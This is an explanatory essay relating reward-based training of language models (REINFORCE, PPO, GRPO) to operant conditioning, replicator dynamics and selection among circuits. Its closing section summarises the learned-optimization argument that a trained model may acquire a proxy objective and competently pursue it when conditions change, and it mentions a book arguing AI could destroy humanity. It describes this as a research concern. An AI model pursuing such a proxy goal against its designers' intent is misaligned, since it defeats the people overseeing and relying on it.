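Engineers began building the law of effect into machines while psychologists were still arguing about what reward teaches an animal. In 1961, Donald Michie built MENACE, a machine made of 304 matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for one position on the board and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. To choose a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a win, the operator added beads of the colours MENACE had played, and after a loss took some away. If a colour had 4 of the 20 beads in a box, adding 3 more would raise its chance from 20 to about 30 per cent.

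Training MENACE looks more like natural selection than training a neural network does, because a successful move has more beads in later games. Reward-based training of a language model also uses random choice and reward, but it changes weights that the model uses for all its replies.

### Feedback that grades and feedback that corrects

In the late 1970s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton worked on a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to examine Harry Klopf's idea that neurons behave like hedonists, each applying something like the law of effect to its own synapses. They recall the project in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview marking their 2024 Turing Award. Sutton says Klopf was disappointed that machine learning had become pattern recognition and had lost the idea of agents that learn.

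The project led to the modern field of reinforcement learning, which is a branch of engineering despite its name. In his introduction to a 1992 journal issue on the subject, Sutton wrote that psychologists did not use exactly this term, so he felt free to reserve it for the engineering work.

In the Communications of the ACM interview, Sutton calls the feedback in reinforcement learning "evaluative" and its opposite "instructive". A reward or penalty is a measure of how well the system did, whereas an instruction specifies what it should have done. This closely resembles the immunologists' contrast between selection and instruction. Barto adds that trial and error is a kind of search. He also remembers using reinforcement learning to train multilayer networks before backpropagation appeared, and says that backpropagation is much faster.

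### The REINFORCE rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule from which today's policy-gradient methods descend. Suppose a model gives reply a with probability π(a), and that reply earns reward r(a). The average reward is the sum of π(a) × r(a) over all possible replies. Its slope with respect to any one weight is therefore

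sum over all replies of r(a) × slope of π(a)

A language model has far too many possible replies to add up this sum. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the slope of π(a) equals π(a) × slope of ln π(a). The sum becomes

sum over all replies of π(a) × r(a) × slope of ln π(a)

Each reply now counts in proportion to how often the model gives it, so the sum is an average that sampling can estimate. The procedure draws one reply, obtains its reward and changes every weight by

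learning rate × reward × slope of the log-probability of that reply

Williams proved that, on average, these changes move up the gradient of average reward. He called the family of rules REINFORCE and stressed that they follow the gradient without explicitly estimating it.

### The same reply under instruction and under reward

Suppose a model gives the right reply to a question with probability 0.2, and the reward is 1 for the right reply and 0 for any other. The model computes a score called a logit for each reply, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The slope of the right reply's log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 minus its probability, or 0.8.

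Supervised training uses the right reply as its target, so it raises that reply's logit by 0.8 times the learning rate. REINFORCE raises it by the same amount, but only when the model produces the right reply, which happens one time in five. Otherwise the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The average increase is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times the learning rate.

| Probability of the right reply | Supervised push | Average policy-gradient push |
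|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | about 0.001 |

Supervised training changes the model most when it is least likely to give the right reply. Policy-gradient training changes it very little in that case, because the model has to produce a reply before the reply's consequences can have any effect. This difference in the size of the updates reflects the difference between instruction and selection by consequences, and it exists even though both methods use backpropagation.

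### The baseline

REINFORCE's updates become erratic if all the rewards are positive. Adding 10 to both rewards in the example gives the right reply 11 and a wrong one 10. Sampling the right reply then raises its logit by 8.8 (11 × 0.8), while sampling a wrong one lowers the right reply's logit by 2 (10 × 0.2). The average change is still 0.16, but the standard deviation is 4.32. Most samples lower the right reply's logit, because most are wrong replies and REINFORCE reinforces whatever reply the model gave.

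The remedy is to subtract a baseline, commonly a running average of recent rewards, from the reward before multiplying. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average push unchanged, because probabilities always add up to one and their slopes therefore add up to zero. With the original rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.2, sampling the right reply raises its logit by 0.64, and sampling a wrong one raises the right reply's logit by 0.04. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.24.

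The model now becomes less likely to repeat a wrong reply. But the probability that reply loses goes mainly to other replies that were already likely, right or wrong, and a rare right reply may gain nothing. The feedback still doesn't indicate which reply was right.

Williams notes that a baseline other than the average reward gives the smallest variance, but is harder to estimate. In the example, this baseline is 0.8. Every reply, right or wrong, then moves the right reply's logit by 0.16, but choosing this baseline requires knowing the right reply's probability and reward in advance.

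### What backpropagation adds

In a network whose units all behave randomly, REINFORCE correlates each unit's variations with the reward, without using the connections between units. Each unit learns by its own trial and error, like one of Klopf's neurons. Williams contrasts this with backpropagation, which uses the known connections to calculate whole chains of effects. He also shows how to combine the two methods when only the output units are random. Backpropagation computes the slope of the output's log-probability with respect to every weight, and the reward multiplies those slopes.

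A language model has this arrangement because its layers compute the logits by fixed arithmetic, and chance enters only when the program draws a token. Suppose the right reply's logit is the product of two weights, a = 1 and b = 2, and its probability is 0.2. When the model gives that reply and earns a reward of 1, the pushes are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for a and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for b. A single trial was enough to adjust both weights, even though the weights stayed fixed during the trial and only the reply varied.

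Trial and error is necessary even when the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network whose score has slopes that backpropagation can compute. This is because each token is drawn at random and is either chosen or not, so there are no values in between over which to measure a slope. Williams shows that a continuous output does not have this problem. Suppose a unit outputs its mean, 3, plus random noise of 0.5, and the loss is the squared distance from 5. The slope of the loss is 2 × (3.5 − 5) = −3, so the mean should rise. This one output gives the direction without a better output for comparison. The shortcut is not available with text, or with a check that only returns pass or fail.

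### From REINFORCE to PPO and GRPO

The log-probability of a whole reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single reward at the end gives every token the same credit. When a correct answer contains a mistaken line, that line becomes more probable too, much as Skinner thought food had strengthened whatever his "superstitious" pigeons were doing when it arrived. Williams reports that this version of REINFORCE is especially slow because it spreads credit uniformly over all earlier steps.

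In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is usually the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is often a constant times the logarithm of the reply's new probability divided by its old one. With a constant of 0.1, a reply whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 has about 0.09 subtracted from its reward. One whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.5 has about 0.62 subtracted, so the penalty is heaviest for behaviour that was originally rare.

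Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, makes two main changes to REINFORCE. First, a separate network predicts the reward to expect, and this prediction is the baseline. Second, PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of replies, so it has to allow for the fact that the model has changed since it wrote them. It divides each token's current probability by its probability at the time of writing, and stops pushing a successful token once this ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2. A token at 0.2 gets no further push from its own success above 0.24, and a token at 0.001 gets none above 0.0012. If every batch took a token exactly to the limit, it would need about 35 batches to get from 0.001 to 0.5. (Steps that favour other tokens can still carry it past the limit, because the tokens share weights.)

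Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1, drops the separate prediction network. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 replies out of 10 are right, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right reply gets a credit of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5.

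If every reply in a group is wrong, there are no differences to learn from. With groups of 16, this happens about 3 per cent of the time when the probability of the right reply is 0.2, and about 98 per cent of the time when it is 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, but at a probability of 0.001 the average push on the right reply's logit is still only about 0.004, compared with 0.999 under supervised training.

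Policy-gradient methods remain standard. Lambert's textbook, with revisions up to September 2026, presents them as the method for the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Qiu and colleagues used PPO and GRPO as baselines for their evolution strategy in 2025. GRPO looks more like selection than plain REINFORCE does, because the competing replies exist at the same time and only those that score above the group average become more likely. But the program discards the replies after each update, so none of them leaves copies.

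### A reinforcement rule that yields the replicator equation

In 1973, the economist John Cross used a rule to describe how people learn from payoffs. When someone chooses an option, its probability rises by a learning rate times the payoff times the difference between 1 and its current probability. The other options' probabilities shrink in proportion. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a payoff of 1, choosing an option raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.28.

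The average change follows in two steps. With probability p, the learner chooses the option and p rises by its payoff times (1 − p). Otherwise the learner chooses something else, and p falls by p times that other payoff. Adding these together, with each weighted by how often it happens, gives

p × (payoff of the option − average payoff)

This is the replicator equation, with payoff in place of fitness. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator equation as its steps become small and frequent. In an earlier working paper, they specify that this holds only under certain conditions. They present the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory, which seems right. A single learner can follow the equation on average, so the equation is not evidence of a population.

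An individual learner can also depart from the average. Engineers know Cross's rule as "linear reward-inaction", and Williams shows that it belongs to the REINFORCE family. He notes that it always settles on a single action, sometimes the worse one, although the average movement is towards the better. Suppose the right reply starts with probability 0.2 and earns 1, a wrong reply earns 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. Each wrong reply then cuts the right one's probability by a tenth of its current value, and the learner has about a 12 per cent chance of never giving the right reply. This resembles genetic drift, in which chance can eliminate the fitter variant from a small population.

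### How the softmax slows rare replies

Training a language model changes its logits rather than its probabilities directly, so it does not follow Cross's rule. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that softmax policy gradient changes each logit by the difference between its option's payoff and the average payoff, multiplied by the option's probability. In the replicator equation, the logit changes by that difference alone.

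If we treat all the wrong replies in the example as one alternative, policy gradient raises the right reply's logit by 0.16 and lowers the other's by 0.16, so the gap between them widens by 0.32. With two alternatives, the right reply's probability changes by p(1 − p) times the change in the gap, which is 0.16 × 0.32, or 0.0512, compared with 0.16 under Cross's rule. The table extends the comparison to a rare reply, with all learning rates set to 1 and steps small enough to treat as continuous.

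| Method | Rate of rise at 0.2 | Rate of rise at 0.001 | Time to rise from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.256 | 0.002 | 4 |
| Cross's rule (replicator equation) | 0.16 | 0.001 | 7 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 0.0512 | 0.000002 | 506 |

Almost all of the 506 units of time pass while the reply is still rare. If supervised training first raises its probability to 0.2 and policy gradient then raises it to 0.5, the total time is about 6 units. This helps to explain why developers train on worked examples before they use rewards. Skinner used shaping with pigeons to solve the same problem, that a response must occur before it can be reinforced.

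With three or more options, policy gradient can differ from the replicator equation in direction as well as speed. Hennes and colleagues use a version of matching pennies in which the learner wins by showing the same side of a coin as the opponent, and has a third option that always forfeits the round. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. Suppose the learner's probabilities at the switch are 0.9 for heads, 0.05 for tails and 0.05 for forfeiting. Heads and forfeiting now both earn −1, tails earns 1, and the average is −0.9. Forfeiting is below average, so its probability falls under the replicator equation, at a rate of 0.005. Under softmax policy gradient it rises, at a rate of about 0.0036. Heads is so common that its logit falls much faster than that of forfeiting, so forfeiting gains part of the probability that heads loses.

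In a population that copies itself exactly, a type with below-average fitness never gains share. Under policy gradient, a reply with below-average reward can gain probability, so the Darwinian description of rewarded replies is approximate even when applied only to probabilities. The policy-gradient learner also fell further behind the best single choice as the game got longer, whereas a method equivalent to the replicator equation did not. Hennes and colleagues then removed the extra factor from neural-network training by leaving out the slope of the softmax. Their version learned faster in two simplified forms of poker and in the card game Goofspiel, including when they reversed the rewards partway through.

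The improvement makes updates noisier when the learner sees the result of only one option at a time. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains that an estimate based on a sampled action has to correct for how rarely that action occurs. In softmax policy gradient, this correction cancels against the extra factor. The replicator version lacks that factor, so its updates vary more. For a reply with probability 0.001, one success would move the logit by about 1,000 times the learning rate in the replicator version, compared with about 1 times the learning rate in softmax policy gradient. Some of policy gradient's slowness with rare replies therefore comes from the same factor that keeps its training steadier.

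### Covariance rules and matching

Reward can also produce matching without any population of behaviours. *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* (Loewenstein and Seung, 2006) analyses synapses that change in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity. Suppose a neuron fires whenever a pigeon pecks left, the pigeon divides its pecks equally, and a left peck yields 0.4 rewards on average and a right peck 0.2. The covariance is the variance of the firing (0.25) times the difference in average reward (0.2), or 0.05, so the synapses that favour left grow stronger. On Herrnstein's schedules, pecking left more often lowers the average reward per left peck. The synapses stop changing when the covariance reaches zero. Both keys then yield the same average reward per peck, which is the matching law.

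REINFORCE has the same form for a unit that is either on or off. The change in each weight is the product of the input, the reward minus its baseline, and the unit's output minus its expected output. In *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration*, Loewenstein later showed that covariance rules make choices between two options follow the replicator equation on average. The network's design affects only the speed, which in the paper's examples depends on how probable each choice already is. Softmax policy gradient with two options fits this description.

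McDowell's evolving population of behaviours also produces matching, so matching alone can't show whether an animal learns that way or by a covariance rule. The covariance theory has some direct support from fruit flies. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* compared three simple covariance rules, all of which predict matching, and found that only one also explained the effects of activating the flies' dopamine neurons. More complicated rules could fit the same data.

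A real synapse may have difficulty computing a covariance, because it has to subtract an average that it can only estimate. *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* points out that incomplete subtraction would make a synapse keep strengthening, perhaps until it reached its maximum strength. A computer avoids this problem because it can calculate the exact probability of each output, so even a badly chosen baseline leaves the average update correct.

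Matching does not always earn the most reward. Loewenstein and Seung found that synapses maximise reward if they respond to its covariance with all past activity, not just the most recent. Within a reply, language-model training is closer to using all past activity, because the final reward multiplies the log-probability gradient of every earlier token. A model trained this way should therefore not settle for matching when a different sequence of tokens would earn more, though it may still get stuck for other reasons.

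### How far the comparison with operant conditioning holds

Fernando and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning formally matches selection dynamics but find no true Darwinian replicators in it. The comparison with operant conditioning doesn't require replicators, so it is more likely to fit.

| Feature | Animal in an operant chamber | Language model under policy gradient | Do they match? |
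|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The animal acts, then a consequence follows | The model writes a reply, then a program scores it | Yes |
| Effect of the consequence | Changes how often the animal acts that way in similar situations | Changes how probable the reply is for similar prompts | Yes |
| Content of the feedback | Good or bad, without a correction | A score, without a correction | Yes |
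| Source of the first attempts | Inherited behaviour and earlier learning | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Partly |
| Assignment of credit | An uncertain mechanism in the brain | Backpropagation to every weight | No |
| Return to earlier behaviour | No deliberate pull | Often a penalty for drifting | No |
| Contact with the reward | The animal sees, smells and eats it | The model need never perceive it | No |

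This stage has the features by which psychologists define operant conditioning, so calling it Skinnerian is more than a metaphor. It differs in how it assigns credit, but Skinner's definition leaves the mechanism open. The difference still matters because trial and error determines only which replies to strengthen. To strengthen them, training calculates the change to each of billions of weights by multiplying its exact slope by a single score. In the Communications of the ACM interview, Barto doubts that many people find backpropagation plausible as biology.

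The penalty for drifting loosely resembles what animal trainers call instinctive drift. Raccoons that had learned to drop coins into a box for food began rubbing the coins together instead, as they would with food. But this drift came from the raccoons' instincts and spoiled the training, whereas engineers add the penalty on purpose and choose its strength.

The last mismatch is probably the most important for what a model learns. Adams and Dickinson's rats ate the pellets they worked for and learned which food the lever produced. In policy-gradient training, the score is normally a number in the program that changes the weights, and never appears in the text the model reads. A model may still infer from its training data that someone scores its answers, and whether it could come to want high scores is a separate question. But the update doesn't require the model to represent the reward.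 Thorndike's law of effect therefore describes the REINFORCE update accurately, although it was wrong about these rats after moderate training.

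## Whether training selects among circuits and behaviours already present

Reward-based fine-tuning directly strengthens only the replies that a model produces, so it might just make some existing replies more common. Pretraining might similarly select among circuits, which are parts of a single network that each carry out some identifiable computation. Training would then amplify useful circuits already present in the random starting weights, or useful replies that the model could already produce before any reward. These would correspond to the antibody-making cells that exist before an infection. This would be selection in Price's wide sense but not Darwinian evolution, since nothing need be copied.

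### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often prune 90 per cent of a trained network's weights, removing those closest to zero first, without losing accuracy. If they give the pruned network new random weights and train it from scratch, it usually learns poorly. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether the original starting values made the difference. They trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the surviving weights to their values before training, and trained the smaller network again. They repeated this cycle, pruning a little more each time.

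One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 21 per cent of its weights left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent sooner than the full network. It did no worse than the full network until only about 3 per cent of the weights remained. As a control, Frankle and Carbin gave the same connections new random starting values. At 21 per cent, the network with its original starting values learned 2.51 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. They called such subnetworks "winning tickets", because their connections happened to draw good starting values.

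Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains" a subset of well-initialised weights, which would make training partly a process of selection, but they said they had not tested this. Their experiment shows that a winning ticket can learn the task alone, but the full network may not have relied on it. Ordinary training doesn't remove the other weights, and the researchers could identify the ticket only after training the full network. The ticket also has to be trained before it performs well, so its initial values are only a good starting point. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports experimental and theoretical support for the hypothesis, but lists scaling to larger networks as an open problem and notes that researchers lack an agreed experimental set-up.

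### Working subnetworks in random networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got a stronger result without training the weights at all. They gave every connection in a random network a score, trained only the scores, and kept the highest-scoring connections in each layer. The number of possible subnetworks is enormous, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep half of just 100 weights.

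A random network of 69 million weights contained a subnetwork, made up of 30 per cent of those weights, that could classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified 73.3 per cent of the test images correctly, the same as a smaller standard network with 21.8 million trained weights. Ordinary training of all 69 million weights gave 78.1 per cent. Among the random weights tested, those with random signs and equal size within each layer gave the best result, while normally distributed weights gave 67.95 per cent.

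*Slot Machines* (2021) extends the idea by giving each connection several fixed random values, from which training selects one. A small network for recognising handwritten digits reached 97.0 per cent accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2 per cent with eight.

In one sense this is clearly selection, because every weight in the final subnetwork had its final value from the start. But the full random network performs at chance, and the subnetwork does not operate separately until it is selected using the scores. Before training, the variants that exist are individual weights, and the useful circuit is only one possible combination of them.

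The method also uses the gradient, rather than trial and error, to find the combination. Suppose the loss has a slope of −2 with respect to a unit's input, so the input should rise, and two connections carry a signal of 1 to the unit through weights of 0.5 and −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first connection's score rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second's falls by 0.1. The calculation works even for connections that the subnetwork isn't currently using. Ramanujan and colleagues' method therefore selects by instruction, because the gradient specifies what to keep. Their result shows that choosing among random weights can be enough in a large network, but ordinary training also changes the weights.

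### A race between pathways

Gradient descent can also produce competition inside a network as it changes the weights. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analysed a simplified network with switches that determine the pathways each input uses. The network had to connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output. With 10 of each, there are 100 routes. Either a separate pathway for each route or one pathway shared by all of them could solve the task.

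The shared pathway learns faster because every route contributes to its training. Once it has removed most of the error, the separate pathways have little error left to learn from. A shared pathway also handles routes that were missing from training. In the simulations, the shared pathway reliably won when training covered about 40 per cent of the routes. The threshold was about the same in tests built from photographs and handwritten digits, with 1,600 and 10,000 routes.

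A smaller example shows why one pathway can outgrow another by so much. Suppose two pathways add up to an output with a target of 1. Each pathway's strength is the product of two equal weights, and the first pathway has twice the learning rate of the second.

| Starting strength of both pathways | Final strength of the faster | Final strength of the slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

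The slope for each weight includes the other weight in its pathway, so a strong pathway grows faster than a weak one at the same learning rate. Both pathways also learn from the same error, which shrinks as they grow, much as two strains of bacteria might share a limited food supply. Their shares of the total strength follow the replicator equation exactly. When the pathways start out strong, the error disappears before the faster one can get far ahead. Saxe and colleagues likewise found that shared pathways dominated only when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the network still learned the routes it was trained on but failed on the others.

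This is the best case for selection within a single network, and it needs neither rewards nor random trials. But the example represents each pathway only by its strength. In a real network, a pathway also has to acquire the right computation, which small random weights do not yet contain, so gradient descent builds the competing pathways while they compete.

### Memorising circuits and general circuits

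Researchers have observed competition between identifiable circuits in "grokking", where a network first memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, then much later starts to get the new ones right. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues mainly studied networks that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A network can memorise the answers it has seen or learn a general method.

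Varma and colleagues argue that the memorising circuit forms quickly, while the general circuit forms slowly but gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay pushes weights towards zero, so it eventually favours the general circuit. To stay equally confident, the memorising circuit needs larger weights with every extra example, whereas the general circuit does not. There should therefore be a critical number of examples at which the two are equally efficient.

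This theory makes the surprising prediction that a network that has already learned the general method should lose it if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until the networks made no errors, then continued training on smaller subsets. When the subset was below a threshold size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that the circuits might share control near the threshold. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least 6 clearly settled at middling accuracy, including one at 83 per cent.

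The reversal is good evidence of competition, because changing the data changed which circuit dominated. But grokking can also occur without weight decay, so the explanation is incomplete. Varma and colleagues also warn that language models contain many kinds of circuit with widely varying speeds and efficiencies, so competition between two distinct circuits may be unusual.

The evidence suggests that training both selects among circuits and builds new ones. The random starting weights probably influence which version of a solution emerges, and circuits can displace one another as they grow. But the general circuit for addition developed during training, and gradient descent calculated the changes that strengthened it.

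### One attempt or many

The case for selection may be stronger for behaviours than for circuits, because a pretrained model can already produce many kinds of reply. Researchers test whether reward training adds abilities by comparing models on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a given problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 1 per cent chance becomes about 92 per cent over 256 attempts.

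Reward training can improve this measure for small k and worsen it for large k. Suppose that before reward training, a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
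| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reward training increased success on a single attempt in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but that the base models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. The models tested included Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while success within 256 attempts fell.

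Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the reward-trained model to 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

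They then checked whether the base model was likely to write the reward-trained model's solutions. For two competition problems, these solutions resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. Two problems are a small sample, but the result agrees with the finding that the reward-trained model solved almost no problems outside the base model's range.

Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating text from a stronger model, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-weight model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the distinction between instruction and selection rather well, because distillation supplies a target for every token and so can teach a solution that the model would hardly ever have found. The comparison with reward training is not entirely fair, though, since the distilled model also benefited from its teacher's greater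 knowledge.

### Replies and later evidence

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given more training could eventually overtake the base model. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reported that it could. The researchers continued reward training for much longer and used more varied tasks. Their model of 1.5 billion weights outperformed its starting model across a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model. Curriculum reinforcement learning usually means giving a learner tasks in a planned order of difficulty.

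A simple calculation shows how such gains are possible. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a complete solution is one in ten billion, so nobody would find one by sampling. If rewards on shorter problems raise the chance for each step to 90 per cent, the chance of a complete solution rises to about 35 per cent. Selection acted only on steps the model could already take, but the full solution is, in practice, new. Skinner's shaping of pigeons worked in a similar way.

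Results from training with penalties alone give some support to the selective view. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained only by making wrong answers less probable. They improved on their base models' pass@k scores for k up to 256, often matching PPO and GRPO. Since penalties mainly shift probability to replies that were already likely, the base models must already have been able to produce many of the right answers. The result also suggests that the loss of range in other experiments comes partly from rewarding common successes too strongly, and that trial and error need not cause it.

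Experiments with random or incorrect rewards are harder to interpret. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so it cannot teach mathematics or select answers for being correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the gains to shortcuts that bring out memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) similarly attributes them to contamination, the presence of test problems in the models' earlier training data.

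Contamination may not be the only cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems that its researchers believe were absent from Qwen2.5-Math's data. They find that under random rewards, PPO's limit on each change mainly affects how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens. The model's answers can therefore become more or less varied without it learning which ones are correct. These results are a reason for caution about gains measured on this family of models. Memorised answers could also have helped some of Yue and colleagues' base models at large k, although the same pattern appeared in programming problems dating from August 2024 to January 2025.

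Yue and colleagues' account describes ordinary reward training in early 2025 fairly well, since that training mostly made existing solutions more reliable, but it is less accurate as a general limit on what reward training can do. They note that reward-trained systems for games such as Go discovered new strategies, so trial and error can build new behaviour. For language models, the evidence supports the view that short runs select among existing behaviours, and that training probably also builds new ones when it is long and varied enough for one success to make the next possible.

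"Already present" is also a matter of degree. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem, as would random typing. Rewards can act on a reply with a probability of 1 per cent, but a reply with a probability of one in ten billion is present only in the sense that almost every possible reply is.

### How many weights reward training changes

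If reward training mainly selects existing behaviours, it might need to change relatively little inside the model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after training with rewards or preferences. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had not measurably changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards directly after pretraining, 86 per cent were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

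They then repeated two training runs, freezing all the weights that had not changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least as well as the originals and had almost identical weights. This goes further than the lottery-ticket experiments, which matched a network's accuracy but did not reproduce its final weights. As with lottery tickets, though, the researchers could identify the subnetwork only after training. In runs with different random choices, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 60 per cent, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance.

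Mukherjee and colleagues found that the kind of feedback mattered less than whether the model already assigned the training text a high probability. This is a reason to doubt that rewards switch on a small circuit already in the model.

| Training method | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model's own successful answers | 91.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Text unlike the model's own | 6.8% |
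| Direct preference optimisation | Answers like those from its earlier training | 81.4% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Unfamiliar answers | Under 8% |

Training a model to imitate its own successful answers therefore changed few of its weights, even without a reward in the update. This result supports the view that making existing behaviour more common requires less change than teaching unfamiliar behaviour. It does not show a general difference between reward training and supervised training.

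Rounding exaggerates the effect, but *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding is not the cause. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. A change of less than half a step disappears when the program saves the weight. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises an account in which reward training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour, the structure of the pretrained network steers changes towards certain weights, and rounding hides many of the smallest changes.

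Later work has confirmed the basic observation. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found it consistently enough to base a system on it, which saves time by sending only the changed weights between computers. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues, and that different reward-trained models move their weights in largely unrelated directions. One would expect more closely related directions if the models were all strengthening the same ready-made circuit.

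Even a small share of a model's weights can be a large number. In an 8-billion-weight model with 81.4 per cent unchanged, about 1.5 billion weights have changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread through nearly every layer, and that within each layer they could affect almost every direction in which the layer can transform its input. A small change can also have a large effect. In the network that multiplies its input by *a* = 1 and then by *b* = 2, raising *a* to 3 triples the output while *b* stays the same. The share of weights that change is therefore weak evidence about whether training built something new, and is compatible with selection, new construction or both.

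## What each analogy predicts about the goals of trained models

Much of the interest in comparing training with evolution or conditioning arises because each comparison seems to predict what a model will aim at in new situations. Neither the number of weights that training changes nor the problems the model can solve afterwards shows this. A goal here means an outcome that a system tends to bring about by different means in different circumstances. A proxy goal is one that correlated with low loss or high reward during training but is not identical to either.

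### The argument from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the most careful version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, although its designer was one. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it trains might become one too. Their argument has four steps.

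1. Training judges a network by how well it does on a loss or reward in the training environment.
2. If the network is itself an optimizer, it has its own objective, which the programmers did not write.
3. Several objectives can lead to equally good performance in training.
4. The network may therefore pursue the wrong objective, and do so competently, when its environment changes.

In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, so the rewards cannot favour either goal. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent might go to the door or to a red object. If one training maze in twenty had a blue door, an agent seeking red would fail there, and the rewards would favour seeking doors. The designers would have to think of varying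 the door colour for this to happen.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate their four-step argument, though none of the steps depends on it. Natural selection favoured organisms that spread their genes, but it produced people who pursue other things and sometimes decide not to have children. The researchers call this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

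Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their core argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on Overcoming Bias.

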